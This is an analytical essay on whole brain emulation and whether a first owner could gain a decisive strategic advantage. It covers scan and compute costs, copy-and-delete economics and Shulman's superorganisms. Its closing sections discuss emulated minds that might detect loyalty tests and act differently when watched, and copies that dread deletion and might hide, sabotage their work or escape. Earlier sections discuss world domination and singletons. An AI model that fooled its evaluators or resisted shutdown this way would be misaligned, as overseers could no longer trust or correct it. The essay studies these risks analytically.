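# Decisive strategic advantage from being first to possess brain emulation

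## What is brain emulation, and what counts as a decisive advantage?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing the workings of a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the program behaves as that person would. Such a program, when running, is called an emulation; older writings also use "upload" and "em". Nobody has built an emulation of a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that the first is a few decades away. An emulation of a good engineer could do an engineer's desk work. Its owner could also copy it onto every available computer, and might soon have more engineers than any rival could hire. This raises the question of what would happen if one state or firm had working emulations and nobody else did.

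The debate goes back to the economist Robin Hanson's article *If Uploads Come First* (1994), in the magazine *Extropy*. Hanson and the sociologist James Hughes argued over it in print in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced some of the terms used later in *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006), and he and Anders Sandberg published a technical study, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, in 2008. Later works include Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which the blog Slate Star Codex discussed in *Book Review* in May 2016.

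### From a brain to a program

In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson said that emulating a brain requires a scan of it at fine spatial and chemical resolution, good models of all its cell types, and many fast parallel computers.

The scan is a record of one particular brain's structure. In the usual proposal, technicians would preserve the brain after death, perhaps by vitrification, which turns the tissue into a kind of glass. They would then cut it into very thin slices and image the slices with many electron microscopes at once. Software would trace each nerve fibre from slice to slice to rebuild the wiring in three dimensions.

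Emulating a brain requires more than a map of its wiring. It also requires learning the rules by which neurons compute and how these change over time, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls "functionalization". The changes matter because a brain whose connections stayed fixed could not learn a new job. Biologists had mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by the mid-1980s, but they could not emulate the worm from that map because it did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit, how strong each one is, or how the cells behave from moment to moment.

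The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines an emulation as something that matches a system's outputs by running the same internal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation can match them by any internal means. Even a minimal brain emulation must include approximately all neurons, use an accurate map of the synapses, represent different cell types and work at the timescale on which neurons fire. The report defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

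For questions of power, the test is more practical. Shulman sets aside whether emulations have mental states and asks whether they could replace people in almost any cognitive task. An emulation could do this without predicting exactly what the original person would have said. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes results of differing quality: a faithful copy with the person's knowledge, skills and values; a distorted one that can do mostly the same work but has some inhuman dispositions; and a generic one that starts more or less as an infant, able to learn but without the adult's memories. A government that scanned its best physicist and got a generic emulation would still have to teach it physics. A partial emulation, which models some parts or mechanisms of the brain but not a whole person, would be less capable still, though it could be useful to researchers.

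Emulations differ from de novo AI, which is AI that people design or train without copying a particular brain. Today's large language models are de novo AI, even though they learn from human writing. One comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, likens emulation to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Gradual progress in lock-picking might then lead to a sudden leap in nanotechnology. Similarly, the first owner of an emulation would have a working mind without understanding much about why it works. Hanson accordingly assumes that in an early period people could only run an emulation or leave it off, and could not extract a single ability, such as musical ability, to use by itself.

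### What owners can do with a software mind

Copying is the most important difference from human staff. A human specialist takes a childhood and part of an adulthood to train, and at the end there is one of her. The owner of an emulation trains one and then makes as many as the computers will hold, each with the full skill from its first moment. (How many that is depends on running costs, which are very uncertain.)

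The owner can also save an emulation by storing its complete state at a chosen moment. A template is a saved emulation, often trained or tested, from which the owner makes working copies. Deletion ends a copy and frees its computer for other uses. In reversion, the owner deletes a copy after a period of work and replaces it with a fresh copy of the same saved state, so that fatigue, boredom and changes in attitude do not build up.

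Hanson gives the example of an emulated plumber who is copied a thousand times each morning, with each copy starting a different two-hour job. Afterward, all but one of the copies are ended. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off and goes to work again the next morning. He remembers working only two hours a day, although his employer gets two thousand hours of plumbing daily.

But the employer also loses whatever the other 999 plumbers learned about the city's pipes, unless they wrote it down. Copies are identical only when they are made, and they diverge as each has its own experiences. No known method merges diverged copies back into one person who remembers all their lives, and Hanson assumes that none will exist in the early period. This is plausible because, as Bostrom argues, minds would need a standard format for memories to swap them as files, and first-generation emulations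 would not have one. A thousand emulated scientists would likewise have to read one another's papers to share what they learned.

Finally, the owner can change an emulation's speed. Subjective time is time as an emulation experiences it, so an emulation running at ten times human speed experiences ten subjective years in one calendar year. At sixteen times, Hanson notes, a subjective year passes in about 22 days. He thinks it reasonable to assume that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed over a very wide range. If so, the same computers could run ten copies at human speed or one copy at ten times that speed. The fast copy would be better for a long series of steps that one mind must take in order, and the ten copies would be better for a job that divides into separate parts.

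### Large leads and decisive ones

Lead time is the calendar time between the first owner's working emulation and the nearest rival's. A lead is worth more than its calendar length when emulations think faster than humans. With a lead of six months and a speed of ten times human, each copy has five subjective years before the rival starts, and ten thousand copies have fifty thousand working years between them. Shulman (2011) makes a similar point about AI, that a rival only months behind by date may be many technological generations behind. The total of working years somewhat overstates the leader's advantage, because faster thinking doesn't make concrete set or cell cultures grow any faster.

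Even an enormous lead may not be a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from attack, now and later.

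In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, observed that a thousandfold rise in its productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and that a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought this standard was too demanding, because a project need not outproduce the world if it can get control of a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that it matters a great deal who the first owner is. A firm would need an enormous rise in productivity, far more than a great power that already has an army, a treasury and a large share of the world's industry.

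Bostrom's other term is singleton, which he defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The idea is broader than world government. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, but his examples also include an upload that has enhanced itself into a superintelligence and taken over, and even a moral code that everyone followed and that enforced itself. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

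A decisive strategic advantage is a position that one party holds, while a singleton is a way for the world to be organised. States could create a singleton by treaty even if no party was dominant beforehand, and a party with a decisive advantage might not use it.

The standard example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States instead offered to give up its monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused, and no singleton formed. Bostrom thinks that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to get one. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post doubts this, arguing that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and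 most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

If the advantage was real, the restraint could have several explanations. World conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably destructive. Governments also tend not to risk what they have for a chance at much more, and they follow some rules however much they could gain by breaking them. Bostrom adds that conspirators could turn on one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so everyone involved has reason to leave the existing rules alone. Emulation might weaken this last restraint the most, because an organisation could staff itself with copies of one trusted person. The extreme case is what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations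 whose members are ready to be deleted in the service of shared aims.

### What the first owner would own

"Possessing brain emulation" could mean holding any of four assets, and they do not have to stay together.

Each scan is a file that records one person's brain, and it is only stored data without the means to run it. The emulation software consists of the cell models and the programs that turn a scan into a working mind, and it probably takes longer to develop than any other asset. A rival who stole the software and had scanning equipment could scan new volunteers and would not need the first owner's scans.

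Computers, unlike emulations, cannot be copied or sent over a network. They determine how many emulations can run and how fast, and the pioneer may well not own the most. If there is a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computers already exist to run many copies when the first emulation works, both the first and second owners of an emulation could expand within weeks by buying or renting computers.

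Trained templates are the asset that grows with use. After a year, the first owner might have saved emulations with many subjective years of job experience, along with test results showing which ones stay loyal under pressure. Because a template already contains what was in the scan, a thief who took one template and the software would need only computers.

A pioneer may therefore have different lead times in software, templates and computers. It could be three years ahead in software and templates, then lose that lead in one theft to a rival with twice as many computers.

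### The argument as a chain

The case for a decisive advantage has four links.

1. **Many copies.** The first owner can run enough emulations, fast enough, to outdo any human workforce that a rival could assemble.
2. **A lasting lead.** Rivals do not build, buy or steal the same thing before that workforce has had time to achieve something.
3. **Conversion.** The extra work turns into wealth or force on a scale that changes the balance of power.
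4. **Lock-in.** The leader uses its position to stop others from catching up, and makes the position permanent.

Shulman (2010) argues that if emulations let an economy double in size every few weeks, a single country that used them more freely than others could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. With a large enough lead, it could disarm the rest. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and related technologies allowed it to prevent challenges from within.

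All four links have to hold, so the conclusion is weaker than it seems when one reads the steps in order. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. The estimates would also depend on one another. A very large number of copies makes conversion faster, so a shorter lead would be enough. A single theft can break the second link and, by giving a rival the same workforce, the third and fourth as well. The links may also fail in different ways for different owners. Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would begin taking theirs. A nuclear-armed state has much less reason to fear such a seizure.

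## How near is brain emulation, and how many copies could be run?

The first owner of an emulation gets a large workforce only if each copy needs little enough computing power that many can run at once. That depends on how much biological detail a working copy needs, which nobody knows yet. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power required at different levels of detail, from simplified nerve cells down to molecules. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, their figures for one human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second, a million-billion-fold difference.

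Work on small animals since then has made wiring diagrams far cheaper, but it has not settled the question. The first worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. Methods for recording what neurons do in a living brain have improved more slowly, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell.

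### What the models reproduce

The most advanced model of the roundworm *C. elegans* is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, dividing each into small compartments with realistic ion channels, and links the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles that follows a chemical trail in a zigzag. Because the strengths of the synapses are unknown, the researchers adjusted them until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Many different settings can produce similar activity, so a good match does not prove that the model works the way the worm does.

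The wiring diagram also leaves out the chemical messengers that neurons release outside their synapses. Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on single neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the diagram predicts because of these messengers. No worm simulation that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviewed includes neuropeptides, a large family of them.

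The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have a complete diagram of their wiring. Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, describes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) how a group at Berkeley used that diagram in 2024 to model the fly's response to sugar. The group fed artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming, and its firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, the group had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model cannot fly, court a mate or learn.

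A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has a complete wiring diagram of it, so researchers model pieces of it. Billeh and colleagues (2020) built a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and tuned it until each layer fired at realistic rates. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex. The network predicts how individual neurons will respond to films the mouse has not seen. Under the 2025 report's definitions, it is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it learned to match the neurons' outputs without using their wiring.

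Human-scale simulations have so far been only feasibility tests. Lu and colleagues used about 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs) to simulate around five minutes of activity in 86 billion simplified neurons. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. The test shows that a supercomputer can keep track of that many neurons, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could make them think.

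### Why most models do not learn

Nearly all of these models keep their connections fixed, or let them change only for a second or so. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares this to freezing the weights of an artificial neural network. An emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

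The main obstacle is that nobody can watch the same synapses change over hours or days in an intact brain, because the imaging methods with high enough resolution destroy the tissue. Researchers can study neurons in a dish repeatedly, but activity there may not resemble activity in a brain. Lasting changes in synapses also depend on gene expression, protein synthesis, sleep and hormones, all of which the standard mathematical rules for learning omit.

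Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could matter a lot. The LessWrong analysis notes that people can lose a good deal of brain tissue and still think and speak, whereas common drugs that act on brain chemistry can alter memory and emotion. An emulation with such errors might therefore sound like the original person at first and then drift, somewhat as a person might under years of medication.

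How long a copy stays reliable could determine whether an employer can use it as a researcher. Reverting the copy to an earlier state would limit its drift, but it would still need to remember what it read an hour ago. If it stayed reliable for only ten minutes, it might answer questions or check a page of work, but it couldn't run a long experiment.

### Dates and the price of a scan

Schons thinks a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human. He also expects the first emulations to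 be generic, because researchers will probably combine data from many brains. A copy of a particular engineer, with her memories and skills, would come later.

Sandberg reached broadly similar dates by another method in 2014. He ran a statistical model many times, each time picking random values for the required level of detail, the project's budget and other unknowns, and recorded when emulation became possible. Assuming emulation is possible at all, the model gave a 25% chance of it by 2047, 50% by 2059 and 75% by 2074. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected mainly that in the model computing costs stop falling around 2040. If Hanson is right, computers in the decades when emulation is most likely to arrive will be cheaper than Sandberg assumed.

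Schons expects AI to speed up some steps toward brain emulation a great deal, but he doubts that the gains will multiply through a long sequence of laboratory work in which chemical and biological processes limit the pace. The LessWrong analysis assumes AI far better than any human scientist and still estimates about a year, treating six months as very optimistic. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers would have to test the method on at least one mouse before preparing and imaging the human brain.

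*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. The cheaper method is expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. At the speed of the best demonstration so far, this would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics exist, but not yet at the resolution needed for wiring diagrams. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion. Finishing it within a year would require 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers.

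People or machines must then correct the software's mistakes in tracing the neurons. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts human checking time by a factor of about eighty. That would still leave nearly four billion hours, a year's work for about two million people. A human scan is therefore affordable only if software takes over almost all of this work, as many experts expect it to.

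Scaling up from the mouse at current equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion, which is more than his estimate for the entire first emulation. The lower estimate makes sense only if equipment and storage become much cheaper by the 2040s. At either cost, the first owner would probably scan very few people and rely on copying them.

### What one emulation would cost to run

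*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also gives the most detailed public estimate of running costs. It estimates that one emulation would need the computing capacity of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, which are chips common in AI data centres. With a central figure of 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million for a year of continuous running. The author made these estimates with the help of the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the technical appendices, so they deserve checking.

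The calculation starts from the more detailed of two human-brain models in the 2025 report, which has five compartments per neuron and synapses that change only briefly with use. Running this model would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second if the computer updated every synapse ten thousand times a second, and 98% of those operations would be for synapses. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so at almost all of these updates no signal has arrived. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, which would cut the total computation by an estimated factor of about 25, after allowing for overheads.

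Memory then becomes the limit. The program has to keep the state of some 170 trillion synapses in fast memory, whether or not they are active. With the extra data for learning included and some of the data stored at lower precision, this comes to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the program would need roughly 40,000 chips. The central figure of 20,000 depends on deleting the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works without them.

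The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* broadly supports the scale of the estimate. It suggests that the same model, without lasting learning, would need a machine close in size to xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100s, and it agrees that event-driven programs could greatly reduce the computation. Schons, however, estimates that even a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 GPUs, and he expects them to spend most of their time moving data. So 40,000 seems a safer working figure than 20,000, and the true number could be much higher, because the 2025 report warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

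The computing requirement could also be far lower. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to do the brain's cognitive work, which is several hundred times less than even the LessWrong analysis's figure for event-driven programs. But Carlsmith's estimate is for doing that work by any method, and an emulation has to use the brain's own method.

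Speed has a separate limit. The analysis assumes that the program advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and that every chip must finish one step before any chip starts the next. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each step. With 20,000 chips, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves some time to exchange signals. At ten times, it lasts 10 microseconds, which is less than the arithmetic takes. Adding chips would shorten the arithmetic, but at a hundred times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

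This limit may be less strict than it seems. Signals take several milliseconds to travel between distant parts of a real brain, so distant chips might not have to exchange data at every step, and engineers could design chips specifically for emulation. But Lu's simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, even with much simpler neurons. To reach even five times human speed, a simulation would have to run several hundred times faster than Lu's.

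### Copies, speed and productivity

A simple formula gives the size of the workforce:

labour = copies × speed × productivity

Copies is the number of emulations running at once. Speed is how fast they think compared with a human. Productivity is how much useful work a copy does per subjective hour compared with a skilled employee. Multiplying the three gives the number of skilled employees who would do the same amount of work.

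The LessWrong analysis uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2026. Suppose that the first owner has 1% of these, or 400,000, and that each copy works as well as a skilled employee. The table compares the 2026 estimate with an emulation a thousand times cheaper, and with the thousandfold speed-up that earlier writers often assumed. (Hanson's typical emulation in *The Age of Em* runs at about that speed.)

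| Case | Copies | Speed | Productivity | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 estimate: 20,000 chips per copy | 20 | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| Much cheaper emulation: 20 chips per copy | 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Thousandfold speed with no extra chips | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

In the first case, the owner pays about $7 billion a year for the work of a hundred people. All the AI chips in the world could run about 2,000 emulations, which would do the work of 10,000 people, the staff of one large company. No rival would lose a contest for world power to a workforce of that size, so the first link in the argument fails in this case.

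In the second case the same owner has a workforce of 100,000, and the world's chips could run ten million. But cutting the chips needed per emulation from 20,000 to 20 would be hard, because storing the wiring of a human brain takes about two petabytes and twenty H100s hold less than two terabytes. The owner would have to compress the emulation about a thousandfold, perhaps by training a smaller network to imitate it. Nobody knows whether the smaller network would still reason like the original over weeks of work.

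The third case is less impressive than it looks in the table, because it ignores the extra chips that speed requires. If cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, a copy running at a thousand times human speed needs 200 times as many chips as one running at five times. The owner's 400,000 chips could not run even one such copy. All the world's chips could run ten, which would do the work of 10,000 people, the same as before, because extra speed doesn't increase the total work a fixed stock of computers can do.

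Productivity has less room to rise. An emulation that worked around the clock, with fresh copies replacing tired ones, would work about four times the hours of an ordinary employee, and copying an outstanding worker might multiply output a few times more. But productivity can easily fall close to zero if the copies cannot learn. If they can work at all, the result depends most on the number of chips each copy needs, because plausible values differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

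### Which part comes last

What the first owner gets will depend largely on whether scanning, neuroscience or computing matures last.

If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, the scans and models are ready before there is a machine large enough to run them. The first emulation fills most of a huge data centre and may think more slowly than a person. A second copy requires building or renting another data centre, so the number of copies grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper. Rivals can foresee this and have time to react.

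Suppose neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. Institutions already hold scans of many people, and computers are plentiful, but every attempt to run a scan produces nonsense until one group finds the missing rule for how synapses change. That group could then go from no emulations to a very large number within weeks, because there would already be enough computers to run them (a hardware overhang). It could also choose among many different people to emulate from the start.

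If scanning were the last technology to arrive, emulations would also appear suddenly in large numbers, but they would be thousands of copies of the one or two people whose brains the owner had managed to scan. A rival who already had the models and the computers would mainly need thousands of microscopes and a year to use them, so the lead would depend on who could build the scanning plant fastest.

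Neuroscience currently looks likely to be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. Schons notes that the computers of the 1980s were powerful enough to simulate a worm's few hundred neurons, but that researchers lack the data to set the neurons' parameters. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* adds that it is becoming feasible to map ever-larger brains, but not to record the activity of every cell in them.

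Shulman and Sandberg discussed such a delay for human-level AI in general in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). Sceptics often say that the software is harder than the hardware and may take many decades to work out. Shulman and Sandberg replied that hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so people could run the software in great numbers or at high speed as soon as it arrived. Doubting that the software will arrive soon is therefore a reason to expect a more abrupt change if it ever does.

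The size of this effect for emulation is easy to see. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every two years or so after 2026, it would be about a thousand times larger by the late 2040s. It could then run around two million emulations even if each one needed as many chips' worth of computing as the 2026 estimate says. One percent of that stock would do the work of 100,000 people, the same as in the table's second row, with no compression at all. (Owners would have to want to use the chips this way, when AI might do the same work far more cheaply.)

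Peter Eckersley and Sandberg used similar reasoning in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) to argue that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The 2026 figures seem to support this. An emulation that worked today would be an astonishing scientific result, but too few copies could be run to form a significant army. They suggested, more tentatively, that it might also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because a larger population of emulations could then exist at the start. This conflicts somewhat with their first argument, because the number of computers may keep growing until there is a theory that makes the scans usable. The two arguments are compatible only if the neuroscience arrives soon after the scans.

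Even with a gradual start, access to emulation would be unequal. If a single copy needs 20,000 advanced chips, only governments and the largest firms can own one, so the first owner may face few competitors even though its workforce is small.

### Doubts about feasibility

The most common objection, which Schons attributes to critics in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, is that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still have no convincing digital worm. He answers in the earlier essay that the worm is small but hard to record. Its head swings about twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it moves freely. Larger animals can be easier to record in some respects.

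This explains the failure fairly well, but it doesn't help much with humans. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can see individual cells only in roughly the top millimetre of a mouse's brain, and the human brain is more than a thousand times larger. Researchers will have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex. Schons himself still calls the general approach speculative.

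Critics also point to the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and eventually modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. Without a complete wiring diagram, the project used software that placed neurons according to their known densities, connected them where their branches came close together, then removed connections until the totals looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected in 2021 that this gives a brain with realistic statistics but not the wiring of any actual brain. Newer projects can answer part of this objection by using real wiring diagrams, at least for small animals. They can answer more of it by testing predictions, for example by silencing the same neurons in the model and the animal and checking whether both change in the same way.

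In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that optimism about brain emulation is misplaced, and that emulation is at best no more promising than other speculative routes to superintelligence. He observes that this optimism draws on the theory that thinking is a kind of computation and on progress in mapping the brain's wiring. He also defends a biological view of consciousness, on which the right program might not be enough to produce a mind.

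The point about consciousness matters little here, since the balance of power depends on the work that emulations can do. The doubt about feasibility is harder to dismiss. Supporters reply that emulation doesn't require understanding thought, because copying what the neurons do will also copy the thinking. This works only if there is a level of detail below which the specifics don't matter, which Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. If no such level exists above that of molecules, the computing power required moves toward the top of their 2008 range, and no foreseeable computer could run even one emulation. Work on flies and fish could provide the first real evidence of whether such a level exists, since researchers can add or remove biological detail in a model and see whether it still behaves like the animal.

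## Why might copies of one person outperform a team of different people?

A given stock of computers can run only a limited number of emulations, so an owner who wants more labour from it has to get more out of each copy. Carl Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms contains the main argument that a group of related copies could produce far more than the same number of separate people. The members of such a group accept deletion for the sake of aims they share. In a talk at the Oxford Martin School, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) compared these groups with social insects and multicellular life, where individual ants or cells also die for the good of the whole.

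### Copying a worker at her best

People get tired, bored and distracted, and they need sleep. An emulation's owner could save its state at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and run a copy of that state for each short job. When the job was done, the owner would delete the copy and use the computer to run a fresh one. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn the background, and the owner would then save it again and use copies of the new state for short pieces of the work.

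Shulman suggests that restarting an emulated worker at her best might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The studies he cites, on rest breaks and long hospital shifts, support the idea that tired people do worse, but nobody has measured how much restarting a worker this way would add.

As a rough example, suppose that an owner has 1,000 engineering reports to check, that each takes a rested expert one hour, and that all emulations run at human speed. An emulation living a normal life runs for 24 hours a day and works for eight of them, at an average of 75% of its best pace. It checks six reports a day, which is four hours of running time per report. A peak-state copy spends one hour on its report and another 12 minutes reading instructions and writing up the result. The 1,000 reports therefore take 4,000 hours of running time with emulations living normal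 lives and 1,200 hours with peak-state copies, so the copies get 3.3 times as much done on the same computers.

Most of this gain comes from not running emulations while they sleep or relax. It overlaps with the fourfold gain from round-the-clock work in the previous section, so multiplying the two would count the same hours twice. Hanson (2016) gives a similar figure in *The Age of Em*. He expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they learn from the task is lost.

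Losing what each copy learns could be a large disadvantage. The example assumes that checking one report teaches nothing useful for the next. If practice eventually let a long-lived emulation check reports 3.3 times as fast, peak-state copies would lose their advantage. When the reports are much alike, the owner can avoid the problem by letting one copy practise on fifty of them and saving it as the new template. This works less well when every report teaches something different.

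### Training by trial and deletion

Shulman expects larger gains from training. An emulation's owner could train thousands or even millions of copies in different ways, test them all, build the next template from the best performers, and delete the rest to make room for another round. Because the copies start out identical, differences in their results come from the training or from chance, not from talent or upbringing. A school cannot compare ten methods of teaching a subject on the same pupil, because she already knows the subject after the first.

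The owner could run similar trials on the brain model itself, altering it to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman thinks most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might improve it.

Suppose that ability after training varies among copies with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of a thousand would typically be about 16% better than the average. If half of the variation in test scores is luck, the copy with the best score would be only about 11% better. Ten rounds of copying the top scorer and training the new copies would, at that rate, nearly triple the template's ability, although the gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out.

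The cost depends on the price of running an emulation, which is uncertain. One round that gives a thousand copies a hundred-hour course takes 100,000 hours of running time. At $40,000 an hour, the 2026 estimate for an emulation at human speed, that is $4 billion, and running all the copies at once would take half of the world's AI chips. An early owner might therefore be able to copy its best worker but unable to afford many experiments on her. If emulations were a thousand times cheaper, the round would cost $4 million.

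Some of the lessons from these trials would apply to anyone's emulation, so rivals who heard of them could use them, but others would work only on that particular brain. Shulman points out that the more the methods are specific to one brain, the greater the cumulative advantage of a group of relatives over unrelated people. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on a world of human clones, similarly suggests that certain lines of clones would dominate the occupations that suit them, partly because their members would be cheaper to train and to recruit reliably.

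### Testing loyalty and protecting know-how

An employer who wants to know whether a bookkeeper would steal can perhaps test her once or twice before she notices. The owner of an emulated bookkeeper could put a copy in a staged situation where theft looked safe and profitable, watch what it did, delete it, and try another temptation on a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier tests. Shulman also suggests psychological testing and direct observation of the emulation's software. Every later copy made from the same saved state would start with the motives revealed by the tests.

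If copies resisted a thousand varied temptations without failure, the owner could be about 95% confident that the failure rate in situations of that kind was below 0.3%. This would not cover temptations that the owner had failed to imagine. A disloyal emulation might suspect a test. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation, and to be especially loyal as a result. That helps the owner as long as the suspicion lasts, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of what a copy would do if it were sure the opportunity was real. Inspecting the software may not show whether a copy is loyal either, at least in the early years, when owners could run a mind without understanding how it represents its plans.

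Testing also shows only how the saved state behaves, and a copy that has worked for a year is no longer in that state. Shulman's remedy is to revert copies to the saved state, and members of a superorganism would consent to this. He would use reverted copies as police and treaty inspectors as well as ordinary workers. The owner has to decide how long each copy should run before it is reverted. If a guard is reverted every morning, a friendship or a grievance cannot gradually weaken his loyalty, but he also cannot remember a suspicious visitor from the day before.

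Loyalty would also protect the money spent on training. Suppose a firm spends billions producing an emulated engineer whose work sells for $100 an hour and who costs $40 an hour to run. If anyone could copy her, competitors would keep adding copies until the price of her work fell to about $40, and the firm would never recover its investment. Software companies use patents and copyright against this problem. Shulman expects the law to be less effective for emulations, because labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today, and the incentive for piracy would be larger.

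A self-interested engineer might sell a copy of herself to a rival, who would need only one. Members of a superorganism would not do this, nor would they copy themselves so freely that their own wages collapsed, so the group could keep its profits and spend them on more training without help from a court. But their loyalty would not protect them from an outside thief. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a state's wealth might consist largely of the know-how in such copies, and that a single act of piracy could take it.

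### Why anyone would accept deletion

An owner who controls the computers can delete copies whether they agree or not. Their agreement still matters because they would hold trusted jobs. A copy that dreads being deleted at the end of its shift has reason to hide, bargain, sabotage its work or try to escape.

Identical copies will not necessarily put the group ahead of themselves. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* observed that emulations who all believed the individual to be paramount would not become a superorganism by sharing that belief. A thousand copies of a selfish man would each want to be the one that survived, so the owner needs to copy someone who values the group above their own survival.

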